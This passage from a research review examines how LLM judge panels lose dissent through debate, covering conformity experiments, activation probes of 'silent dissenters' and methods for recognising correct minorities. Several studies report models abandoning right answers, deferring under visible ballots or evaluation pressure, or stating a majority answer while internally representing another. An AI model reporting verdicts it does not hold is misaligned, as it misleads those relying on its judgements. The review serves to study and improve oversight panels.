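Shu's main concern is that debate erased dissent that had flagged two-thirds of the panel's errors. Of the 24 errors, 16 did come on split votes. But the panel had split on about 60 per cent of the programs, so checking the same number of programs at random would have caught about 60 per cent of the errors. The majority was wrong on 9.1 per cent of the split programs and 7.0 per cent of the unanimous ones. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

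Close votes are a better warning of error. Across all 600 programs, the blind majority was right on 65.3 per cent of four-to-three votes and 85.5 per cent of the rest. Rechecking only the 98 programs with four-to-three votes, about a sixth of the total, would have found 34 of the panel's 107 errors.

Most of those close votes dropped out during the debate. Shu removed a program as soon as any judge's reply lacked a readable verdict, which eliminated 277 of the 600 programs in the first debate round. The judges had split four to three on 31.1 per cent of the dropped programs and 3.7 per cent of the others. The blind majority had been right on 70.8 per cent of the dropped programs and 92.0 per cent of the others. Shu acknowledges that the 291 programs in the table are therefore unusually easy.

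One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu excluded it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent. But this check covers only 298 programs, so it restores hardly any of the contested ones.

The experiment is good evidence that debate removes mild disagreement about easy programs, but much weaker evidence about close votes, where dissent is most informative. Only 12 of the four-to-three splits remained after the first debate round. On ten of them, at least six judges then agreed. The panel's decision improved on two of the 12 and got worse on none.

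### Arguments, verdicts or a second look

A judge may change its verdict because of a peer's argument, because of the peer's verdict alone, or because it is judging the program a second time. To separate these causes, Shu repeated the first debate round with different parts missing. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version of the round.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous programs | Share of the rise in full debate |
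|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 43.2% | – |
| No peers, only a request for a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

The second row is the most surprising. Judges that can't see one another will converge only if something else shifts their verdicts in the same direction. The judges may have corrected careless mistakes on a second look. The new prompt may also have made them more lenient, which would raise agreement because most of the programs worked.

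Reasons added only 4.3 percentage points to the effect of bare verdicts. Eighteen programs became unanimous only when the judges saw reasons, and six only when they did not. However, arguments had little chance to persuade, because each judge saw only a short excerpt and had to keep its own reply under 400 tokens (a few hundred words). The percentages in the last column also don't separate the causes of each flip, since a judge that would have changed its verdict on a second look alone may have changed it because of an argument when it saw one.

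Shu reports that 89.5 per cent of the flips in the random version went towards the majority shown, and concludes that random labels steered the judges. The labels were a poor test of this because each had an 82 per cent chance of being "correct", to match the judges' usual rate. Unless the six labels were tied, their majority was therefore "correct" about 99 per cent of the time. A judge that ignored the labels and became more lenient would have moved with the majority almost every time. Labels with an equal chance of being "correct" or "incorrect" would have been much more informative.

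At least one change of verdict looks like deference to the majority. A dissenting judge had found a real bug, then changed its verdict and explained that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts, from 0.7 per cent for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1 per cent for Doubao-Seed-1.6, and they ranked in almost the same order when the peers' verdicts were random. The differences could reflect how readily each model defers, but a model that makes more careless mistakes would also change its verdict more often.

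#### Three kinds of switching

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to individual answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers followed all five on 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed. Starting from the same blind vote, each copy answered again in three separate versions, one without seeing its peers, one after seeing their answers, and one after seeing their answers and reasons.

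The researchers classed a copy as unstable if it changed its answer without seeing any peers. They used the term strict conformity for copies that kept their answer without peers but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. The last group switched only after reading the peers' reasons.

| What it took to change the answer | Number of changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
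|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look without peers | 1,923 | 23.5% | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 30.7% | 36.4% | 32.9% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 487 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 35.9% |

On a second look without peers, 37 per cent of the 5,200 answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3 per cent met the definition of strict conformity. Counting every answer that changed after a debate would have given a much higher figure, because more than half of the copies that changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers also changed them without seeing those answers.

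The changes in the last row are the most likely to reflect persuasion by argument, but they were no more reliable than the others. Reasons led 146 copies to switch to a right answer and 166 to switch away from one.

Random variation blurs these categories. On a set of science questions, pairs of answers from the same copy of GPT-4o to an identical prompt disagreed 22.4 per cent of the time, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Some copies that kept their answer when asked again would therefore have changed it on another attempt, and some apparent conformity is probably chance. The share of unstable answers varies among models, from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often (48 per cent) when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them sometimes makes a model's answers more stable.

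A separate test shows that models respond to what an argument says. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and gave the model one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 per cent of the time when the peer gave no argument, 78 per cent when the peer added general text that didn't address the problem, and 87 per cent when it added a plausible but false explanation. The corresponding rates were 20, 12 and 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23, 36 and 54 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with a specific false explanation than with general text, although the explanations were also longer.

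### Evidence or social pressure

A model that follows verdicts given without reasons may be treating them as evidence (informational influence) or doing something closer to fitting in with a group (normative influence). Researchers can test which it is, without assuming that the model wants approval, by keeping the evidence the same and changing whether there is a group to please.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open-weight models answer a question, read six lines stating a wrong answer, and then answer again. When the lines were unattributed and read only "The answer is B", the models gave up 66.5 per cent of their right answers, compared with 10.3 per cent after a simple request to double-check. The rate was 57.4 per cent when the lines were attributed to numbered people and 79.4 per cent when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors.

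Lines asserting the right answer had a similar effect in the other direction, correcting 63.1 per cent of the models' errors. Hu and Qu therefore think that most of what looks like conformity is informational. That is probably right for these models, although removing the speaker may not remove every source of authority, because a model may take a bare assertion in the prompt as a hint from the user.

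#### Uncertainty and repetition

If models treat others' answers as evidence, they should conform more when they are unsure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in four small models in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024). They adapted Asch's experiment by having up to nine invented participants give the same wrong answer to questions that the model had answered correctly alone. Models conformed more on questions where they had been less confident. Across 57 school and university subjects, Llama 3 also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity.

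The models may still not weigh evidence sensibly. Hu and Qu found that a model's confidence in its first answer was a poor predictor of whether that answer would change. Even when a model had given its first answer a probability above 99 per cent, the lines with no speaker changed it more than half the time.

The form of the prompt also affects how much models conform. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that everyone had chosen B, the models conformed much less, although the information was the same. The researchers suspected that the models paid too much attention to the repeated answer. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in Hu and Qu's test of two models, a single line with no speaker produced even more conformity than six lines did.

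Zhu and colleagues found that adding one participant with a different wrong answer greatly reduced conformity in the two most susceptible models, much as a single dissenter did for Asch's students. They also found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less than versions without that training. Du and colleagues had suspected that such training makes models agreeable in debates, but this finding suggests that it isn't the only cause and may sometimes reduce conformity.

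#### Named ballots and assigned opinions

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, varied who could see the votes while keeping the evidence the same. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display bananas or apples, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that several people preferred the other. When four people preferred the other fruit, four of the six models voted with them more often if everyone could see who had voted for what. GPT-5.1 hardly changed its votes when they were visible, but it followed the others more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation.

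This is the best evidence in these studies for something like normative influence, because the choice of fruit had no right answer and a named ballot gives no information about fruit. But the model's "private preference" was only a line in its prompt. The model may have inferred that it should play a cooperative colleague, which is a way of following instructions.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) has the same problem. Its prompts told 16 of 20 agents to oppose a policy privately and led them to believe that most others supported it. In the group discussion, 64 to 94 per cent of those agents failed to object, depending on the model. When the prompts left out the instruction to fit in and the hints about what others thought, 52 to 92 per cent still failed to object. The scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, so these figures include agents that avoided the issue without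 endorsing the policy. The experiment shows that models can keep an assigned opinion to themselves, but not how often they hide verdicts they reached on their own.

Newer and larger models seem to defer mainly when more than one answer is reasonable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on ten sentences with a missing word. They asked each question 100 times with and without invented participants who all chose the same word. Ten participants raised the share of answers with that word by an average of 49 percentage points if the model gave it fairly often on its own, by 30 points if the model had never given it but it had a similar meaning, and by almost zero if it had a very different meaning.

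Asch's students sometimes denied what they could plainly see, but these models almost never did anything similar. Most blanks had several suitable words, so a model could usually accept the others' choice without giving a wrong answer. The results may not apply to hard questions with plausible wrong answers, where dissent on an AI panel matters most.

### What remains inside a model that gives in

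Jury researchers can ask a juror what verdict she would have reached alone. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for something comparable in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to get from the building to Spain and then to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge.

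Ni and Zou first had each model answer alone and kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer on 8 per cent of the questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25 per cent, Qwen3.6-27B on 39 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B on 90 per cent.

The peers' wording made a large difference. When they correctly said that the building was in Spain but then gave Rome as Spain's capital, Llama gave in on 8 per cent of the questions, Qwen3.5-4B on none and Gemma on 24 per cent. Three of the four models therefore resisted a unanimous majority when its mistake was easy to see. But the peers' mention of Spain may by itself have made the models more likely to answer Madrid.

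#### Reading the unstated step

Ni and Zou looked for the bridge with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how the activations in one layer of a language model tend to affect the words the model eventually produces. The lens can therefore rank the model's whole vocabulary by how strongly those activations promote each word. Ni and Zou applied it just before the model gave its second answer. They measured how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means that the two ranked there equally often, and the maximum score is 1.

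They also ran a version that hid the model's own earlier answer from it. The scores below are for models that gave in.

| | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score, answer visible | Bridge score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

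All four models still represented the bridge while stating the majority's answer, even with their own first answer hidden. They can't have worked backwards from that answer, so they must have worked out the bridge again from the question. Ni and Zou had registered this prediction before running the test, which makes the result more credible. The size of the scores depends on the cut-off, though. Counting only the top 10 words reduces the first score in the third column to 0.12 and the others to zero.

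Hiding the earlier answer also made three of the four models give in more often, with Qwen3.5-4B's rate rising from 8 to 89 per cent. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise resisted the group far better after writing down their own answers. An AI panel's apparent independence may therefore depend on whether its prompts repeat each member's earlier verdict.

#### A represented premise is not a belief

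Ni and Zou use the term "silent dissenter" for a model that gives in but still represents the bridge, which is a step towards the right answer. They caution that this doesn't mean the model believes its original answer. Someone who reads a question about the Sagrada Familia may think of Spain even if they are about to say "Rome" for a different reason. Similarly, a model may represent the bridge and then give the peers' answer more weight.

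Models that gave in also tended to represent the bridge behind the peers' answer, such as Italy. On average, these models showed signs of both lines of thought, so neither can simply be read as a model's opinion.

The measure also missed most cases in which models were known to be only complying. In one control, a coordinator told each model which answer to report regardless of what it believed, and the models nearly always obeyed. The bridge score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other three. A low score therefore can't show that a model has been persuaded.

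Ni and Zou also strengthened the activations associated with the original bridge. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41 per cent of tests on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 per cent when they strengthened those for an unrelated place. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19 and 9 per cent, and the intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama. The abandoned reasoning was still usable in at least the smaller Qwen model, which is some evidence that the model was only complying. However, Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results.

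In debates among three copies of each model, a vote based on the hidden answers in the models' activations was slightly less accurate after the first round than a vote based on their stated answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the vote based on hidden answers was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the stated vote.

### When joining the majority makes sense

Being outnumbered can give a model a good reason to change its answer, even if it doesn't follow the majority's argument. If seven judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the odds that a six-to-one majority is right are 1,024 to 1. Even if shared errors made the six votes worth only two independent ones, the odds would still be about 4 to 1. In Shu's blind votes, the majority was right about two-thirds of the time even when it won by one vote. To maximise its own accuracy, a judge with no special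 reason to favour its own answer should usually have switched.

Hao and colleagues found that switching to a peer's answer did more good than harm when a right answer was available. After seeing their peers' answers, copies that began wrong and had at least one correct peer moved to the right answer 33 per cent of the time. Copies that began right moved to a peer's wrong answer 24 per cent of the time. When copies also saw the peers' reasons, the figures were 40 and 32 per cent. These comparisons include only copies that had kept their answer on a second look, and they adjust for how many peers supported the original answer.

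But whether the models corrected a wrong answer depended mostly on how many peers had the right one. In a further test, Hao and colleagues gave copies that had started with a wrong answer four invented peers and varied how many of them were right. The copies ended with the right answer 5.6 per cent of the time when no peer had it, 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. In the actual panels, half of the steadily wrong copies had no correct peer, and only 11 per cent faced a correct majority.

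Reading the arguments made the panel's majority no more accurate than a second look without peers did. The majority was right on 76.2 per cent of the 4,900 questions in the blind vote, and on 77.35 per cent after either a second look or a full exchange of reasons. Compared with the second look, the exchange corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions but made it wrong on another 107, and it used 57 per cent more text.

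#### Debates that lose right answers

In other debates, accuracy fell more often than it rose. Wynn and colleagues tested ten panels of three models, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each panel answered common-sense questions, exam questions and school maths problems. The researchers compared the panel's majority answer before the models saw each other's responses with its majority answer after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine.

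All ten panels got worse on common-sense questions. The largest drop was on exam questions, where a panel of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent correct. But on the same questions a panel with one model of each kind improved from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent, and six of the ten panels improved on school maths. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Three copies of Mistral ended with 24.4 per cent on the exam questions, about what guessing would give, so some of the losses may come from a weak model handling a long prompt poorly.

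Across all the debates, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it, and less likely when more members agreed with them. This resembles Asch's finding, but a lone model may also have changed its answer because it was unsure to begin with, since a question that only one member gets right is usually hard. Wynn and colleagues also didn't test whether models would change their answers when reconsidering alone, and Hao and colleagues' results suggest that some of these answers would have changed without a debate.

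Wynn and colleagues tried to make the models more resistant by telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The models still abandoned at least as many correct answers as before, and in many cases more. If they had been giving in merely to be agreeable, the instruction might have helped. But a model that takes its peers' agreement as a sign of the truth has no reason to respond to it, because it already sees joining them as the way to be right.

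## How often is the outvoted model right, and can it be recognised?

In the most detailed test of split panels, the outvoted model was right about a quarter of the time, which is too often to ignore but not often enough to justify siding with it by default. Several methods can recognise some correct minorities, but they usually add only a few percentage points to a panel's accuracy. The most successful ones first have to learn from questions with known answers.

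### One split in four

He and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks. The models voted blind and then debated for two rounds. After the debate, the panel was still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1 per cent), and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5 per cent). This count excludes any correct dissenter that switched to the majority's answer during the debate.

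The majority was right on 74.3 per cent of the 1,754 questions. The minority was right on another 175, or 10 per cent, so someone who always knew which side of a split to believe would have reached 84.3 per cent. By He and colleagues' count, always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 answers and made 511 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 19.2 percentage points.

A rate of one in four doesn't prove that the models share errors. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right in a two-to-one split with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the minority with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The minority's share of the splits is therefore

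3*p*(1 − *p*)² / [3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²] = 1 − *p*.

If models made independent errors and were each right 75 per cent of the time, the minority would be right in 25 per cent of their splits. When there are more options, independent models rarely choose the same wrong answer, so the higher rates on two multiple-choice benchmarks, 42 and 47 per cent, are better evidence of shared errors.

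The overall rate may not be typical either. He and colleagues don't explain how they chose their questions, and their majority was right on only 70.8 per cent of those from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a single small Qwen model on the same benchmark in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, and it scored 91 per cent. He and colleagues' questions may have been unusually hard, or their scoring may have counted the same answer written in two ways as a disagreement.

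### Reading the debate log

He and colleagues built a system, Minority Sentinel, that decides when to override the majority. They judge it by its net gain,

(correct overrides − wrong overrides) / all questions.

If every wrong override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, overriding the majority improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right. Before any sign is considered, the odds against the minority are 511 to 175, or about 2.9 to 1. A sign that the minority is right therefore justifies an override only if it is more than about 2.9 times as common among correct minorities as among wrong ones.

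The system looks for such signs in 22 features of the debate log. Ten describe how the models behaved, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout, how often each side added new arguments, and how often other models endorsed its reasoning. Four describe the votes, but two of these can't help because in every two-to-one split the final margin is 1 and the number of different final answers is 2. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without seeing the right answer. It notes, for example, whether the minority found a logical error, and scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5.

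LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, learns from splits with known answers to estimate from these features the probability that the minority is right. The system overrides the majority on a new split if this probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on each benchmark. Among those that preserved at least 95 per cent of the majority's right decisions, they kept the one with the highest net gain.

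| Benchmark | Questions | Two-to-one splits | Minority right | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 96 | 33 | 14 (42%) | 5 | 0 | 5.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 253 | 115 | 54 (47%) | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 137 | 76 | 16 (21%) | 11 | 0 | 8.03 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths exams) | 726 | 236 | 49 (21%) | 16 | 7 | 1.24 |
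| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 210 | 76 | 21 (28%) | 3 | 0 | 1.43 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 332 | 150 | 21 (14%) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,754 | 686 | 175 (26%) | 39 | 9 | 1.71 |

The system overrode the majority on 48 of the 686 splits and was right on 39 of those 48, a share of 81.2 per cent that He and colleagues call "flip precision". The panel's accuracy rose from 74.3 to about 76.0 per cent, but 136 of the 175 correct minorities were still outvoted.

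The system did best on school maths, where a dissenter can point to a specific arithmetic error. The prompts may partly explain its worst errors. GPT-4o-mini was the minority in six of the nine wrong overrides, and its prompt had told it to distrust groupthink and to change its answer only if it found a real error in its own logic. A model's refusal to change its answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the model was told to hold firm.

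#### Did tuning inflate the gain?

He and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on separate questions by dividing the splits into five parts and predicting each part with a classifier trained on the other four. But they chose each benchmark's threshold using the same predictions they scored. This kind of search can hardly produce a loss, because a high enough threshold means no overrides and a net gain of zero. The positive result on all six benchmarks is therefore weak evidence, and on WinoGrande it comes from a single override.

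With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the net gain falls to 1.08 points, and even that figure uses the threshold that turned out best. He and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds and got a positive gain every time. Each repeat tuned its thresholds on the same questions, so this shows that the result doesn't depend on the seed, but not that it would hold for new questions. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting on the smaller benchmarks.

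A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold suggests that the log contains useful information. Given one correct minority and one wrong one, the classifier rated the correct one higher 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 96 per cent on GSM8K but only 58 per cent on WinoGrande. The system can probably recognise some correct minorities, but its gain on new questions is likely to be below 1.71 points and perhaps below 1.

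Anyone using the classifier would also need some splits with known answers to set the threshold for overriding the majority. No shared threshold below 0.61 produced a gain. The best threshold would be 0.5 if the classifier's probabilities were accurate, so it was overestimating the minority's chances.

#### Is it free of model judgement?

He and colleagues argue that a classifier that isn't a language model can avoid the blind spots that language models share. Their system avoids them only partly, because eight of its features are GPT-4o's opinions, and GPT-4o comes from the same company as one of the debaters. Without those eight features, the system still made 32 correct overrides and 7 wrong ones, a net gain of 1.43 points. The gain was 0.57 points with only those eight and 1.25 with only the ten behavioural features. These differences come from only a handful of overrides, and He and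 colleagues retuned the thresholds each time, so the ranking of these feature sets is uncertain.

A more serious limit is that the system acts only on splits. The majority was wrong on about 451 questions, and on 276 of these no dissenting model was right. He and colleagues describe the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong. If so, all 276 errors fell outside the two-to-one splits, and the panel was wrong on 26 per cent of its other verdicts, about as often as on the split ones. But some of the 276 were probably splits in which both sides were wrong. He and colleagues never examine unanimous errors, so their experiment can't show whether unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones.

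### Asking another model to decide

A simpler approach is to have a strong model read the debate and pick the answer. When GPT-4o did this in a study by He and colleagues, it overrode the panel's answer 164 times and was right in only 70 of those cases (42.7 per cent). The panel's accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

When GPT-4o overrode the majority, it was right much more often than the 25.5 per cent expected from overriding splits at random, but less often than the 50 per cent it needed. It also recovered 40 per cent of the correct minorities, compared with the classifier's 22 per cent. It could therefore recognise some correct minorities, even if it shared the debaters' blind spots, as He and colleagues conclude.

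The comparison favours the classifier, because He and colleagues used the answer key to tune when the classifier should act, while GPT-4o had to rule on every split. A fairer test would have had GPT-4o rate its confidence and tuned a threshold for it in the same way. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger one might well be right in more than half of its overrides.

### Checking the step where the reasoning divides

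An arbiter may do better if it compares only the steps on which the models disagree. Yang and colleagues' system, AgentAuditor, splits each model's solution into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that branches wherever the solutions differ. At each fork, AgentAuditor gives a language model the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. The language model chooses a branch by checking the facts, the logic and the conditions of the question, and continues until it reaches an answer.

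In one of their examples, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so they need three of each. One model adds the two kinds of slice together, although the pizzas are cut differently, and another counts seven people instead of six. Both mistakes are easy to miss in a fluent solution but fairly obvious at the step where the models' solutions diverge.

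Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on forks with known answers, balancing the examples so that it couldn't rely on a branch's popularity. In panels of small Llama and Qwen models, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 points across four benchmarks. The gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K with the strongest of these models, where the majority was already right more than 92 per cent of the time.

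Two sets of general-knowledge questions allow a closer comparison with an ordinary judge that reads the full solutions.

| | MuSiQue: accuracy | MuSiQue: overrides that were right | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | – | 59.9% | – |
| Judge reading full solutions | 30.5% | 21.9% | 58.5% | 29.8% |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3% | 21.0% | 60.9% | 28.4% |
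| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2% | 25.8% | 63.4% | 38.8% |

Most of AgentAuditor's overrides were wrong, yet accuracy rose. This is possible because the questions were open-ended, so an override could replace one wrong answer with another without lowering accuracy. The published rates imply that about 26 per cent of the trained auditor's overrides on MuSiQue corrected an error, 11 per cent replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the other 63 per cent made no difference. These precision figures therefore aren't comparable with He and colleagues' 81.2 per cent. The contested questions may also include some on which all three models gave different answers, leaving no majority to override.

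The judge had no training, so the fairer comparison is with the untrained auditor. That auditor's overrides were right no more often than the judge's, but they replaced fewer than half as many right answers with wrong ones. So looking at the forks seems to help mainly by preventing bad overrides, and training then helps the auditor find more good ones.

An arbiter of this kind can choose only from the answers the models gave. None of the three models had the right answer in 83.1 per cent of the majority's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2 per cent on TriviaQA. Of the remaining errors, where at least one model was right, the trained auditor corrected 64.8 per cent on MuSiQue and 47.7 per cent on TriviaQA.

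This also limits a more optimistic theoretical result. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate among judges beats their first majority vote under several assumptions, including that at least one judge starts from correct reasoning. But the judges in their model weigh all the responses together, so several responses that misread the task can still outweigh one that reads it correctly.

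### Giving some votes more weight

A panel can also let a better model outvote several worse ones. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for models whose errors are independent. If a question has *K* options and a model is right with probability *x*, its vote should have the weight

*w* = ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)].

Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. The first has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and the others each have a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. When the first disagrees with the other two, it wins by 2.20 to 0.81 and is right 80 per cent of the time. If all the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes a majority vote.

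Ai and colleagues also estimate the weights without an answer key, from how often the models agree. In the example, the strong model agrees with each weak one 58 per cent of the time, while the weak ones agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. The model that agrees most with the others is therefore probably the most accurate. This inference can fail if two weak models share many errors, because they will often agree when both are wrong. The estimated weights still beat the majority vote when Ai and colleagues used two models from each of two families.

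For a panel of GPT-4o and three smaller models, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They corrected 1,821 of the majority's wrong answers and replaced 659 correct ones with wrong ones. On UltraFeedback, where the models chose the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent. But GPT-4o alone scored 91 per cent on MMLU, so anyone who knew it was the best model would have done better there by using it alone.

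These gains also overstate how many correct minorities prevailed over a majority because of the weights. The panels had four members, and majority voting has no good way to settle a two-to-two tie. Some of the improvement must come from breaking these ties well, which doesn't involve overriding a majority.

#### Does confidence help?

A model's stated confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether it is right when outvoted. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected repeated answers from five open-weight models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. Neither following the most confident answer nor weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a single answer from one model. Stated confidence was only weakly related to whether an answer was right, and about as weakly related to whether it agreed with the other answers.

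In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models' confidence was so uninformative that they left it out of their analysis. Weighting each model by its accuracy on earlier assignments did no better than using the best single model. All three models marked weak work too high and strong work too low, and no choice of weights can remove an error that every model makes in the same direction.

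### The surprisingly popular answer

Among people, a correct minority can sometimes be recognised because its members expect to be outvoted. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer. Their rule selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses the vote.

Two questions illustrate the rule: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, two-thirds of people answer yes to each. On both questions, the yes voters are 67 per cent sure and the no voters 83 per cent sure, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can tell the questions apart.

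The predictions can. On Philadelphia, yes voters expect 86 per cent of people to say yes, because the city is famous and they assume that everyone will think as they do. No voters know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect many others to be fooled, so they predict 71 per cent. The average prediction is

⅔ × 86% + ⅓ × 71% ≈ 81%.

Only 67 per cent actually say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins. On Columbia, which is less well known, yes voters predict that 50 per cent will say yes and no voters predict 25 per cent, for an average of 42 per cent. The actual share is higher, at 67 per cent, so "yes" wins.

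Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The artworks show why it can help a minority. Most people know that expensive paintings are rare, so they guess low. A majority of art professionals recognised a $100,000 work as expensive only about 10 per cent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 to about 25 per cent.

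#### Does it work for language models?

*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the idea to text from single models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and gained up to 24 points on TruthfulQA. Later tests on groups of models have been much less encouraging.

Ai and colleagues estimated the expected votes from how often the models' answers matched, without asking for predictions. They prove that, for independent models that do at least as well as guessing, the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. The rule was less accurate than majority voting in all 16 panels on MMLU and in 12 on a task about whether mothers would listen to a health message, but more accurate in 15 on UltraFeedback. Ties may explain some of the UltraFeedback wins, because they are common when four models choose between two options.

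Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did ask the models to predict the vote, and the rule gave no consistent improvement. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time. The exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models failed, and on such questions the answer that models favour will usually be wrong. The result is therefore not a useful finding about models in general.

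The rule works only if a minority has the right answer and expects the others to miss it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict one another's answers better than they identify the truth, so the second condition is probably easier for them to meet. The Pennsylvanians who know that Harrisburg is the state capital have a fact that their neighbours lack, but models trained on much the same text have fewer such facts.

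## How can a panel keep dissent and act on it?

A panel can keep its dissent at almost no cost by storing every member's blind vote, but acting on that dissent is harder. Sending close votes for a further check makes sense when an error costs several times as much as a check. Letting a few dissenters block approval stops more bad outputs but also more good ones. Instructing a model to disagree has achieved little so far, while making one model responsible for the whole result has worked better on some tasks.

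### Store the first votes and test early

Most of the disagreement among Shu's judges disappeared in one round of debate, and nearly as much disappeared when they reconsidered alone. A designer should therefore record each member's verdict before prompting the members again for any reason. The members have to answer once anyway, so the only extra requirement is storing those answers.

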